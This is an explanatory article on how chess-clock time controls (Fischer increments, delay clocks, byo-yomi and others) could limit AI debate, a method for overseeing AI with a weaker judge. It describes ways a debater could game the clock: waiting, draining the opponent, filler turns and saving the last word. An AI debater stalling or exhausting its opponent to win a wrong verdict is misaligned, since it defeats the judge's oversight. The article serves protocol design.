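# Chess-clock time budgets for AI debate: Fischer increments, delay clocks and stalling

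## AI debate and what a clock would have to limit

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer to accept. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

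Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings of their answers. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes doubtful when the answer is a proof thousands of pages long. Researchers call the task of giving accurate feedback on such answers scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to judges' "limited skills and time". In debate, a second system, about as capable as the first, looks for flaws in the answer and shows them to the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

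AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two uses, since voting methods aim to improve the group's answers and have no outside judge to convince.

### The 2018 game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater loses whatever the other gains in its chance of winning. In the original version both debaters may choose the same answer, though later experiments usually assign them opposite ones.

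Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, then switches to Alaska when Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In principle, the debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. A fixed limit on the number of statements can decide the verdict, since Alice would win this debate if it stopped after three statements and Bob would win if it stopped after four.

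The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. Debates can stay short, on this view, because they follow a single line of argument. Alice and Bob each answer the other's last point instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through admits defeat.

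The first test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Cutting the budget to four pixels lowered the judge's accuracy on random pixels by 11.2 percentage points but the honest side's win rate by only 3.7, so debate worked well with a small budget in this toy setting.

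Whether the hypothesis holds for arguments in ordinary language is still an open question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while weaker language models acting as judges made no comparable gains in most settings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic.

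### Why a debate needs a limit

In an AI debate, the judge's attention is the first resource to run out. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time, and they concede that such a judge may be weaker or more prone to error. Length can also sway a judge for bad reasons. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their early runs, the critic's replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers.

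However, a transcript can be much longer than the portion the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call human time "one of the most expensive resources" and count only the parts of a transcript that the judge must inspect. In their protocols, one debater may write out a very long computation while the other points to a single step for the judge to check. A limit meant to save the judge's time would not restrict most of that text.

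OpenAI warned in 2018 that debaters use more computation than a system that simply answers, so less safe methods that need less computation might win out. Most of the extra computation goes into training. The developer may have to run a great many debates before the opening answers are trustworthy, but after that a user can take the answer and skip the argument.

Deadlines are a separate matter. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, Irving and colleagues envisage a debate over each action during training. The system can only work out an action after taking the previous one, so one late verdict delays every later action.

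A limit also gives a losing debater a reason to stall until it is reached. Irving and colleagues describe a 100-move debate about who would win a long game. Alice may say that the game will take too long to resolve, then play to delay her loss while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob fails to win within 100 moves, the judge should accept that the question is too hard. They intend this to let debaters admit ignorance honestly, but a debater who knows the answer and dislikes it has the same reason to run out the 100 moves.

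### Seconds, visible words and private reasoning

A limit could count elapsed time, the tokens of argument the judge sees, or the tokens of reasoning a debater produces in private. A token, the unit of a language model's output, is roughly a short word or part of one. These quantities only loosely match the reasons for a limit. Meeting a deadline depends on elapsed time, the demand on the judge's attention depends on the visible argument, and computing cost depends on both visible and private tokens.

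Running time does not grow in proportion to the number of tokens generated. In *RedDebate* (2025), a study of models that debate to make their responses safer, an extra agent added about 10.6% to the tokens generated but only 6.3% to the running time. Faster hardware also generates the same text in less time, so a clock that counted seconds would favour the debater on the faster machine unless both ran on the same one.

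The time a debater takes to respond can also help reveal who is lying. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people and noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they showed the judge nothing from a round until both speeches were in. In OpenAI's informal games, players usually slowed the judge's questions to be fair to the liar, who needed time to invent consistent details. Among people, then, time pressure seems to make lying harder than honest debating. That may not hold for AI systems, and a system trained to win could learn to imitate an honest debater's timing if the judge could see it.

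Private reasoning is easy to overlook because nobody in the debate reads it. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says these tokens are hidden from the developer but still take up space in the model's context and are billed. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, an answer on the company's developer forum, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens followed by a 300-token reply, billed as about 3,300 tokens. A limit on visible text would have covered one eleventh of that total. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues eventually adopted applied only to visible text, namely critiques and rebuttals, while each debater's reasoning stayed hidden from both the judge and the opponent.

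### The two-sided clock

Chess players have used a special clock to divide time since the London tournament of 1883. *Article 6* of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) laws defines it as two time displays connected so that only one can run at a time. After moving, a player presses the clock, which pauses that player's display and starts the opponent's, so each player's time runs only during their own turn. A player whose time runs out before completing the required moves loses the game, unless the opponent could not deliver checkmate by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw.

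In a debate, each side's base budget would be the time or tokens it starts with. Suppose each debater gets 2,000 tokens of visible argument in total. The judge then reads at most 4,000 tokens, however many turns the debaters take, and each debater can use 50 tokens on an easy reply and 900 on the point that matters. A limit of 200 tokens per turn doesn't let debaters save tokens for a later turn, and it caps the total only if there is also a limit on the number of turns (a turn cap). Separate clocks also stop one side from using up the other's time, whereas under a single shared deadline, Bob could talk until Alice had none left.

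Some features of debate have no counterpart in chess. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, so a clock would have had to run for both debaters at once. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge also took turns, asking questions and giving feedback, but a chess clock times only two participants.

The rule that a player who runs out of time loses is harder to apply to debate. Chess players accept it as part of the game, but a debate is meant to find the true answer, and an honest debater that ran out of tokens would lose even if it was right. The rules could instead stop a debater that runs out from writing more and have the judge decide from what both sides have already written.

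### Four ways to stall

Michael and colleagues argue that debate can work only if debaters do not win by tricking the judge, confusing the judge or prolonging the debate indefinitely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training will reinforce stalling wherever it helps a debater win. Stalling can take four forms, and one example can illustrate them all. Alice argues that a software update contains a dangerous fault, Bob argues that it is safe, and the operators will install it at midnight unless the judge has ruled against it.

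Waiting means letting one's own clock run to postpone the result. Bob has no reply to Alice's evidence, so he says nothing until midnight passes. A clock that counts seconds would run down during his silence and eventually end his turn. A token budget would need a time limit as well, because a silent debater uses no tokens.

Draining means making moves that take more effort to answer than to make. Bob lists thirty earlier updates in a few lines and asserts that each had the same feature and did no harm, and Alice needs a paragraph to answer each one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes arguments that force the honest side to spend many rounds explaining away a single point, until the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression. How well draining works depends on the judging rules as well as the clock. The instructions to debaters in *When Two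 LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat any unanswered argument as conceded, which would force Alice to answer all thirty. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to accept a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments as sufficient, so Alice could answer only the weakest example.

A filler turn is one that a debater takes only to prolong the exchange or to collect the credit that some clocks add for every turn, such as Fischer's increment. For example, Bob writes that his earlier point stands and passes the turn back. Even without credits, a budget of 2,000 tokens allows 400 such turns if each uses five.

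Saving for the last word means holding back budget for a final turn that the opponent cannot answer. For example, Bob might keep 600 tokens until Alice has spent all of hers, then present a new test result. An unanswered turn can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had changed sides and closed the debate before anyone could reply. They recommend requiring debaters to always argue as if another turn may follow.

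The effect of speaking last depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found a bias towards the second speaker. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports the opposite for human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Debaters may also leave budget unused for reasons other than stalling. In another of the 2018 games, two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so she has reason to be truthful as long as he still has his reveal. A clock that removed unused budget would also remove that threat.

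Anyone running a debate on a chess clock would have to decide what the clock counts, how large the base budget is, whether a turn earns any credit, and what happens to a side that runs out. These choices involve trade-offs. A small base budget in seconds leaves Bob little time to wait, but it also lets him use up Alice's time with fewer of his thirty examples.

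## Fischer's clock: extra time for every move

Bobby Fischer, the American world chess champion from 1972 to 1975, designed a clock that starts each player with a base budget and adds a fixed amount of time, now called a Fischer increment, for every move. He applied for a US patent in August 1988 and received it in November 1989. In the patent, *Digital chess clock* (1989), he made three complaints about the time limits of the day, two of which also apply to debates.

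### Faults of the older limits

Serious tournaments typically gave each player two hours for the first 40 moves and another hour for every 20 moves after that. Unused time carried over, and a player who had not made 40 moves in two hours lost. That averaged three minutes a move, but players could divide the time as they liked, and many left themselves only a few minutes for the last ten moves. In Fischer's extreme example, a player spends an hour and 59 minutes on 20 moves and then has three seconds for each of the next 20. He wrote that blunders made in this rush decided many games, and that skill at budgeting time should matter less.

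Hartston (1992) was unimpressed by Fischer's clock, remarking in *Chess*, a column in The Independent, that nobody had seen two hours for 40 moves as a problem. Chess players can reasonably treat time management as part of the game, but that is harder to defend in a debate, since how well Alice spreads out her tokens has no bearing on whether the software update is dangerous.

Fischer's second complaint was that adjourned games tested a player's team more than the player. Many games stopped after four to six hours and resumed the next day. One player sealed the next move in an envelope, and both then analysed the position overnight with friends, reference books and, increasingly, computers. Top Soviet players had teams of grandmasters to help them.

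The third fault appeared in speed chess, where each player had five or ten minutes for the whole game. This limit capped the length of a game, unlike the tournament limit, under which organisers added as many one-hour periods as a game needed. But a player with a completely won position could still lose, because the opponent only had to avoid checkmate until that player's time ran out. A losing debater can use up an opponent's budget in much the same way.

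### The increment and its bound

Fischer's worked example starts each player with 62 minutes, a base budget of 60 plus the first two-minute increment. The first player spends 10 seconds on the first move, which leaves 61:50, and the increment raises this to 63:50. The same player's second move takes 45 seconds, which leaves 63:05, and another increment brings the clock to 65:05, more than the player had at the start. A player who spends exactly two minutes on every move begins each one with 62 minutes.

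Call the base budget B, the increment i and the number of moves n, and suppose that the first increment arrives before the first move. By the time a player completes move n, the clock has supplied the base budget and n increments, and the player cannot have spent more than that:

time used by one side over n moves ≤ B + n·i

Together, the two players can use at most 2(B + n·i), and the same formula holds if B and i count tokens. With Fischer's numbers, one player can use at most 140 minutes over 40 moves, 220 over 80 and 300 over 120. With an increment, the total is finite only if the number of moves is finite. In speed chess without an increment, i is zero and the limit is 2B.

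The formula also loosely limits how long a player can spend on a single move. Someone who plays 30 moves at 10 seconds each under Fischer's settings gains 110 seconds per move and starts move 31 with 117 minutes, all of which they can spend on that move. A delay clock would not allow this, because unused seconds are lost. The patent presents the increment as a way to even out the pace of play, since nobody can gain an hour at once by reaching move 40, but this works only for players who have not saved up time. In a debate timed in seconds, a side that had answered quickly for 30 turns could then stay silent for almost two hours.

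FIDE now limits increments to between 2 and 60 seconds, so Fischer's two minutes would be too long. Because nobody knows a game's length in advance, FIDE's Laws classify games by assuming 60 moves and adding 60 increments to the base budget. A total of ten minutes or less is blitz, and a total between ten minutes and an hour is rapid. Fischer's suggestion for speed chess, three minutes plus two seconds a move, comes to five minutes and counts as blitz.

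At the slower end, FIDE plans to make 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move a standard control for classical chess that needs no special approval, according to ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026). This gives each player 90 minutes for a 60-move game. The longest decisive FIDE-rated game, played in London in 2024, lasted 272 moves, and the same setting would have given each player 196 minutes. An organiser can therefore plan for the length of a typical game but can't guarantee a maximum.

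The patent's claims also cover a clock that subtracts a fixed amount of time for every move. Fischer's worked examples only add time, and he suggests no use for subtraction. If the clock subtracted d per move from a starting budget B, a player could use at most B − n·d over n moves and never make more than B/d moves. This would suit chess poorly, because long games are often good ones. In a debate, it would penalize filler turns and limit the number of turns without a separate rule.

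### The 1992 match

The clock was first built in 1992, when Fischer returned after 20 years to play Boris Spassky, whom he had beaten for the title. Mark Weeks's *1992 Fischer - Spassky Rematch* reports that the first working model took five days to build. Each player started with 111 minutes and gained one minute per move. The clock also added 40 minutes after move 40, 30 after move 60 and 20 after move 80. The patent had suggested this variation to spread the base budget over the game. OlimpBase's *Friendly match* gives the same settings. The 111 minutes included the first increment, so B in the formula is 110 and the lump sums are extra.

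The match rules allowed no adjournments, and some games became very long. Hartston's column of 20 October 1992 reported that game 19 lasted 84 moves and nine hours, and that Fischer was so tired he spoiled a totally winning position. Game 21 lasted 64 moves and eight hours, and Spassky lost what had looked like a certain draw. Hartston wrote that Fischer's cure for adjournments was "beginning to look worse than the disease". Two days later, The Independent's *Chess draw* (1992) reported another eight-hour game, this time over 80 moves, in which Fischer was a pawn ahead after five hours and then came close to losing.

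Over 84 moves, the settings allowed each player 110 minutes of base budget, 84 of increments and 90 in lump sums, for a total of 284 minutes a side. The limit for both players was therefore 9 hours and 28 minutes, and the game reportedly took nine hours. The move count for game 21 is uncertain by a few moves, since the full score in the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Results* (1992) runs to move 67. At 67 moves, the limit for both players was 8 hours and 14 minutes. The reported durations are round numbers, but the players seem to have used nearly all the time available in both games. They had difficult positions to think about, so this did not require stalling.

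The increment only partly explains the exhaustion. It supplied less than a third of each player's time in game 19. The older limits described in the patent would have given each player even more time, 300 minutes for 84 moves, but would probably have split the game over two days, whereas the players now had to finish in one sitting. A nine-hour debate would tire a human judge in the same way, but not an AI debater.

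The match did less to show whether the clock prevented time trouble. Winter's *Instant Fischer* (1993) reviewed six books on the match and found their comments on the clock broadly favourable. One, by Leonid Shamkovich and Jan Cartier, states that coverage of the match never mentioned time trouble. This is wrong, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Fischer Takes 6-3 Lead in Chess Rematch* reported that Spassky got into severe time trouble in game 16 and resigned after Fischer's 34th move. Still, the clock guaranteed Spassky at least a minute for every move, whereas under the older limits he could have been down to a few seconds.

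### Playing on to win on time

That guarantee weakens the tactic Fischer disliked in speed chess. Suppose a player has a won position but needs m more moves to deliver checkmate, with R seconds left before the next increment. Without an increment, the player can spend an average of R/m seconds on each move. An increment of i seconds raises that average to R/m + i. If R is 20 seconds and m is 40, a two-second increment raises the average from half a second to two and a half. A losing player who drags out the game increases m, which pushes R/m towards zero, but with the increment the winning player still has an average of at least i seconds per move.

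The patent goes a little too far in concluding that players will no longer have an incentive to "play out hopelessly lost positions in the hope of winning by time forfeit". Two seconds are enough for a strong player to give a simple checkmate, but a difficult endgame may need far more thought, in which case the losing player still has reason to play on and hope for a mistake.

The protection would be weaker in a debate. A chess player can make only one move at a time, so each new problem comes with a new increment. Bob can put thirty examples into a single turn, and Alice would earn only one increment for answering all of them. Even if Bob raised only one example per turn, her reserve would shrink whenever an answer used more than the increment.

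FIDE's guidelines for games without an increment rely on the arbiter, the official who supervises play. They apply to standard and rapid games when the organiser has announced them in advance. A player who has the move and less than two minutes left may ask for a five-second increment for both sides. The request counts as a draw offer. If the opponent declines and the arbiter agrees to the request, the game continues with the increment and the opponent receives two extra minutes.

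Where that option does not apply, the player may claim a draw before time runs out by arguing that the opponent cannot win "by normal means" or is not trying to. FIDE defines normal means as playing positively to try to win, or having "a realistic chance of winning the game other than just flag-fall" (the moment a player's time expires). The arbiter can accept the claim, reject it or watch more of the game before deciding. If the arbiter rejects the claim, the opponent gets two extra minutes, which discourages players from making claims just to get a rest. The arbiter can still declare a draw after the claimant's time has run out if the opponent was not making sufficient attempts to win.

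These guidelines exclude blitz, which covers the five- and ten-minute games that Fischer complained about. In blitz, the increment is the main protection against an opponent who plays only for time. Its advantage is that nobody has to work out what the opponent is trying to do. A chess arbiter can at least study the board to see whether one side is making progress, but the judge in an AI debate may be unable to tell whether Bob's latest point is a serious argument or an attempt to exhaust Alice.

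### Quick moves and repeated positions

The increment also rewards players for moving quickly. A move that takes t seconds changes the reserve by i − t, so any move faster than the increment adds to it. Fischer counted this as an advantage, writing that players would be "encouraged to make additional moves in order to gain additional time". He was thinking of players who would otherwise spend half an hour on one move, but players can also gain time by making moves that achieve nothing.

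The simplest way to collect extra time is to repeat a position. Suppose a player has ten seconds left, a 30-second increment and a queen that can check the enemy king from either of two squares. The queen alternates between them while the king moves aside and then back. After two moves by each side, the position is the same as before, but if each check took one second, the player now has 68 seconds. The opponent can reply just as quickly and gains time too, so the manoeuvre need not improve the player's share of the time, but it gives the player about a minute more to think about what to do next.

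Chess limits this with rules about repeated positions. When the same position occurs for the third time, even if other positions came in between, the player whose turn it is may claim a draw. A player may also claim just before playing the move that will produce the third occurrence. At the fifth occurrence, the game ends in a draw without a claim. A player who wants to win can therefore safely complete the cycle once, but completing it again risks a draw. The rule does not deter a losing player, who would welcome a draw, so the opponent then has to find a way out of the repetition.

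Players can also shuffle their pieces without repeating a position. FIDE's Laws therefore let a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game is drawn automatically after 75, unless the last move is checkmate. With a 30-second increment, a player who made 49 one-second moves would gain almost 24 minutes before anyone could claim the draw.

The 75-move rule and the finite number of pieces put a ceiling on n. The 16 pawns can each move at most six times, and there are 30 pieces to capture, so at most 126 moves in a game can restart the count. That leaves at most 127 stretches of 75 moves for each side, or 9,525 moves. At 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, each player could then use about 80 hours. This ceiling is useless for planning a tournament because games end much sooner, by checkmate, resignation or an agreed draw.

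A debate has no such limit unless its organisers add one. Filler turns are also easier in a debate, where Bob can make one with only a few tokens. A chess player cannot pass, and the Laws treat pressing the clock without moving as an illegal move. The first offence gives the opponent two extra minutes in a standard game, and the second normally loses the game. A player must therefore make a legal move to gain each increment, and that move may damage their own position.

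Copying the repetition rule would not be straightforward either. A program can check whether two chess positions are the same, but if Bob repeats an argument in new words, someone has to decide whether it is a new argument. A draw would also suit Bob, since the update would then go ahead.

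## Delay clocks and other overtime rules

Fischer's increment lets a player build up time by making quick moves that achieve nothing. A delay clock prevents this by waiting a few seconds on each move before it starts counting down. Unused delay seconds are not added to the player's reserve, so the reserve can never grow.

According to *Which 'extra time per move' methods are there?*, a page by the Dutch chess-clock maker DGT, the Soviet grandmaster David Bronstein proposed a delay clock in 1969. Fischer applied for his patent 19 years later. In *Defining "Bronstein" in the US Chess rulebook*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, Bill Smythe guesses that Fischer's idea came first and that Bronstein objected to it because a player in time trouble could gain two increments by repeating a position. DGT's date counts against this guess, but a delay clock does partly solve the problem. With a 30-second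 delay, a player gains no time by giving two quick checks, but could still spend 30 seconds on each and so think for a minute without using the reserve.

### Two displays for the same allowance

American players mostly use the simple delay, which DGT calls the US delay. Suppose a player has 120 seconds left and a five-second delay, and takes 17 seconds to move. The display stays at 120 for five seconds and then counts down for twelve more, reaching 108. If the player had moved within five seconds, it would still show 120.

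Bronstein's version includes the delay in the displayed time. The same player starts the move at 125 seconds, the countdown begins at once, and after 17 seconds the display shows 108. When the player ends the move, the clock adds back the delay or the time the move took, whichever is smaller. Here that is five seconds, so the next move starts at 113, which is 108 seconds of reserve plus a new five-second delay. A three-second move would have taken the display from 125 to 122 and back to 125.

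This example comes from *Bronstein time*, another discussion on the US Chess forum, in which one contributor also proves the general case. Let M be the reserve at the start of a move, d the delay and t the time the move takes. Under either rule:

reserve after the move = M − max(0, t − d)

The simple delay clock waits d seconds and then counts down from M, while the Bronstein clock counts down from M + d. On either clock, a player who never moves runs out of time after M + d seconds. FIDE's *Glossary of Terms in the Laws of Chess* has an entry for "delay (Bronstein) mode", but the rule it refers to describes the simple delay, in which the main time starts counting down only after the extra time has expired. The mismatch is harmless because both rules allot the same time.

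Players still disagree about whether the Bronstein or the simple delay display is better. DGT (2014) notes in its DGT 3000 clock manual that Bronstein's display shows all the time a player has but not whether the free seconds have run out. The simple delay display does show this, which helps players who want to use almost all of the free time on every move. The choice would not matter to an AI debater, since software could report both the total time and the free seconds left.

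Simple delay and Bronstein delay are equivalent only if the Bronstein clock adds the delay before the first move as well. In *10 second delay*, also from the US Chess forum, a contributor imagines a player with one minute and a five-second delay who spends 61 seconds on a move. With simple delay, the player has four seconds left. A Bronstein clock that starts at 1:00 instead of 1:05 runs out a second before the player moves. The player loses five seconds over the whole game, so nobody may notice the mistake until a player is almost out of time. Debate software could make the same mistake by adding the free time only after the first turn.

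The 2007 edition of *U.S. Backgammon Clock Rules and Procedures* required Bronstein clocks, but the 2013 edition requires a simple delay. The allowance stayed at 12 seconds a move, and the reserve stayed at two minutes per point of match length, less one minute for each point already scored. The US Backgammon Federation's draft tournament rules (USBGF, 2023) kept the 12-second simple delay.

### The American patent

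Frank Camaratta and William Goichberg applied for a patent on a simple delay clock on 10 March 1994. The US patent office granted it on 30 May 1995 as *Chess Clock* (1995), with the US Chess Federation as its owner. Like Fischer, they wanted to stop players from losing on time in winning positions. In their example, one player has a queen and a pawn or two against a lone bishop, but only 15 seconds left of an hour. With a six-second delay, that player can make any number of moves in under six seconds each and still have all 15 seconds left.

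Camaratta and Goichberg objected that Fischer's increments could make games much longer, and that players need to know in advance when each round will start and end. They were comparing his increment of two minutes a move with a delay of a few seconds, and most of the difference in length comes from those numbers. With an hour of base budget, a two-minute increment allows each player 180 minutes over 60 moves, while a six-second increment or delay allows 66. A delay shortens games only by the free seconds that players leave unused, which an increment would add to their clocks.

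The patent also suggests switching the delay on only when a player is down to the last five or ten seconds, for both players or just for that one. This shortens the game because earlier moves get no free time. Some blockchain disputes use a related rule, the top-up, which adds time to a side's clock only when it has less than a set minimum for its next turn. Another variation gives a weaker player a longer delay. In a debate, Alice could get a longer delay than Bob because she has to answer his thirty examples, but the organisers would have to know beforehand which side had the harder job.

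### Three quick moves and a slow one

The two kinds of clock can produce different results with the same settings. Suppose a player has a base budget of 30 seconds and an allowance of 20 seconds a move, starting with the first. The player makes three moves in five seconds each and then takes 60 seconds on the fourth.

| Move | Time taken | Fischer clock, start of move | Fischer clock, end of move | Delay reserve, start of move | Delay reserve, end of move |
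|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 50 s | 45 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 2 | 5 s | 65 s | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 3 | 5 s | 80 s | 75 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 4 | 60 s | 95 s | 35 s | 30 s | Runs out after 50 s |

The Fischer player finishes the fourth move with 35 seconds left, before the next credit. The delay player has 20 free seconds and 30 in reserve, and runs out of time ten seconds before finishing the move. The outcomes differ because only the Fischer player kept the 45 seconds of allowance left unused on the three quick moves.

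With base budget B and delay d, the most a player can spend on one move is therefore:

longest possible move = B + d

Only a player with an untouched reserve can spend that much. The total over n moves follows from adding the charged and free time. A player can spend at most B seconds of reserve in the whole game and d free seconds on each move, so:

time used by one side over n moves ≤ B + n·d

This is the same limit as Fischer's, with d in place of i. In the example, the limit is 110 seconds for four moves. The Fischer player has spent 75 seconds and has 35 left, whereas the delay player runs out of time after 65. A delay player can reach the limit only by spending at least d on every move.

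In a debate, a delay clock would discourage waiting because it allows less time for a single turn than Fischer's increment does. With an hour of base budget and a two-minute delay, a side could stay silent for at most 62 minutes in one turn, however quickly it had answered before, compared with almost two hours under Fischer's increment. This also limits how much time a debater could save for the last word, though it could still keep the whole base budget for a final turn.

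But an honest debater may need that flexibility. If Alice answers three weak points briefly and then needs a long turn for the important one, she is in the same position as the delay player in the table. A delay clock also gives her no reason to be brief. If the first 100 tokens of each turn don't count against her budget and she needs only 40, she may as well fill the other 60, and the judge has to read them.

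A player who always moves within the delay never uses any reserve time. A contributor to *10 second delay* recalls the grandmasters Walter Browne and Alexander Ivanov playing a dozen moves "on the delay" and delivering mate. Woolsey (2008), in *Clocks in Backgammon*, describes matches with 12 free seconds a move and a 22-minute reserve, in which a 25-second move uses 13 seconds of reserve. He usually uses only two or three minutes of reserve in a whole match, and suggests that beginners practise with just 30 seconds of reserve to see that they can manage.

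This helps Alice if Bob has used up most of her reserve, but it also lets Bob stall. On the clock in the table, he could post a filler turn every 19 seconds and always have 30 seconds left. A hundred of these turns would take more than half an hour. If the debate counts tokens, he can keep sending short messages without using any of his base budget. A delay clock therefore also needs a turn cap. With a cap of ten turns, each side could use at most 230 seconds.

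### Byo-yomi in Go

Players of the board game Go use an overtime system called byo-yomi, Japanese for "counting the seconds". A player who has used up the main time gets one or more short periods. If the player moves before the current period ends, that period starts again in full for the next move. A player who takes longer loses that period and goes on to the next one. A player who runs out of the last period normally loses the game under the event's rules.

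Top-level matches have nine hours of main time and then five periods of one minute, according to DGT. When the main time ends, the clock shows five minutes. It resets to five minutes after a 50-second move and to four after a move of between one and two minutes. A move of between two and three minutes uses up two periods. Ordinary games have an hour and a half to two hours of main time, usually followed by 20 or 30 seconds a move.

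In byo-yomi with k periods of length p, a player can spend up to p on every overtime move and can lose all but one of the periods. The total over n overtime moves is therefore at most (n + k − 1)·p, or 44 minutes for 40 moves with five one-minute periods. A delay clock with a four-minute reserve and a one-minute delay has the same limit, but a 61-second move uses only one second of the reserve, while in byo-yomi it uses up a whole one-minute period.

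This penalizes waiting only after the main time has run out. Bob could use up nine hours first, so a debate with a deadline would need a much smaller base budget. He can't save up overtime for the last word by taking short turns, but filler turns that fit within a period still carry no penalty. Alice always gets one period per turn, which protects her against a long series of small points but not against thirty examples at once.

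Canadian byo-yomi sets a period for a block of moves, such as five minutes for ten moves. When the player completes the block, the next one starts with a full five minutes, regardless of how much time was left. In a debate, this would encourage filler turns, because each one counts towards the ten. A debater who spent one second on each of nine filler turns would have 4 minutes and 51 seconds for the tenth turn.

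### The hourglass clock

An hourglass clock takes time from the player who is thinking and gives it to the opponent. DGT Projects (2003) included this mode on its DGT XL clock as an alternative to five-minute chess. If both players start with 60 seconds and the first player uses 20 seconds on a move, the clocks show 40 and 80. If the second player then uses five seconds, they show 45 and 75.

If each player starts with B seconds and they have used U₁ and U₂ seconds so far, the first player has B − U₁ + U₂ seconds left. That player runs out only after using B seconds more than the opponent. The game's total length has no limit, since two players who always take 30 seconds a move can go on indefinitely.

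The hourglass clock discourages waiting more strongly than any other clock, because each second of silence gives the opponent another second. But the same rule rewards a debater for draining the opponent's budget. Suppose both debaters start with 2,000 tokens, and Bob repeatedly makes a 20-token claim that takes Alice 300 tokens to answer. Each exchange moves 280 tokens from her budget to his, so after seven exchanges she has 40 tokens and he has 3,960. Under separate budgets with no credits, she would run out during her seventh answer, but Bob would have only 1,860 tokens left for his final turn. The hourglass also does little against filler turns, since a five-token turn from Bob gives Alice only five more tokens.

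### Points for extra time in Scrabble

Scrabble players have to finish the game even if they run out of time, so they lose points for overrunning. *North American School Scrabble Championship Rules* gives each team 25 minutes before the penalty starts. The usual tournament penalty has been ten points for each minute or part of a minute, so a player who is 61 seconds over loses 20. A player who goes ten minutes over loses the game. The North American players' association, NASPA, was taking comments on a revised rulebook until February 2026, so the penalty may have changed.

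Such a penalty would let an honest debater finish an answer without automatically losing. It would discourage a side that still hoped to win from waiting, since each extra minute would lose it points. It would deter Bob less if he already expected to lose, or if he cared more about getting past midnight than about the points. It also wouldn't deter stalling within the base budget.

A debate ends with a verdict on which answer is right, rather than a score as in Scrabble. If lost points could change that verdict, the judge might reject a true answer because its defender was slow. The developer could instead reduce the slow debater's training reward without changing the verdict. Draining would still be worthwhile, because Bob could force Alice to overrun and lower her reward even in debates she won. If her lost reward went to Bob to keep the game zero-sum, he would have an even stronger reason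 to drain her time.

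## Blockchain dispute games that run on chess clocks

Some blockchain networks already use chess clocks to time two-sided disputes judged by a referee that can't afford to check the whole question. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, can also run programs, but each step of computation costs money. Networks called optimistic rollups therefore process transactions on their own machines and post only the results to Ethereum, which accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held by the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

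A false result could let an attacker withdraw other people's money, and an endless dispute would stop honest users from withdrawing their own. The designers of these networks have therefore had to limit both waiting and draining by opponents who stand to gain a lot.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a computation of 1,024 steps from the same starting state and end up with different final states, where a state is the full contents of the computer's memory. The referee can run only one step. Bob posts his final state and Alice challenges it, so Bob must post the state he claims the computation had reached after step 512. Alice then picks the half that contains the error, which is the second half if she agrees with that state and the first if she doesn't. Bob posts the state in the middle of that half, and they continue. After ten halvings, one step remains, and they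 agree on its starting state but not its result. The referee runs that step and rules against whoever gave the wrong result.

Bob can't avoid this by choosing his midpoints cleverly. The stretch in dispute always begins with a correct state and ends with a false one. If he posts a true midpoint, this holds for the second half, and if he posts a false one, it holds for the first. A computation of n steps takes log₂ n halvings, so doubling its length adds only one more. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of 2⁵⁵ steps, about 36 quadrillion, which would take 55 halvings.

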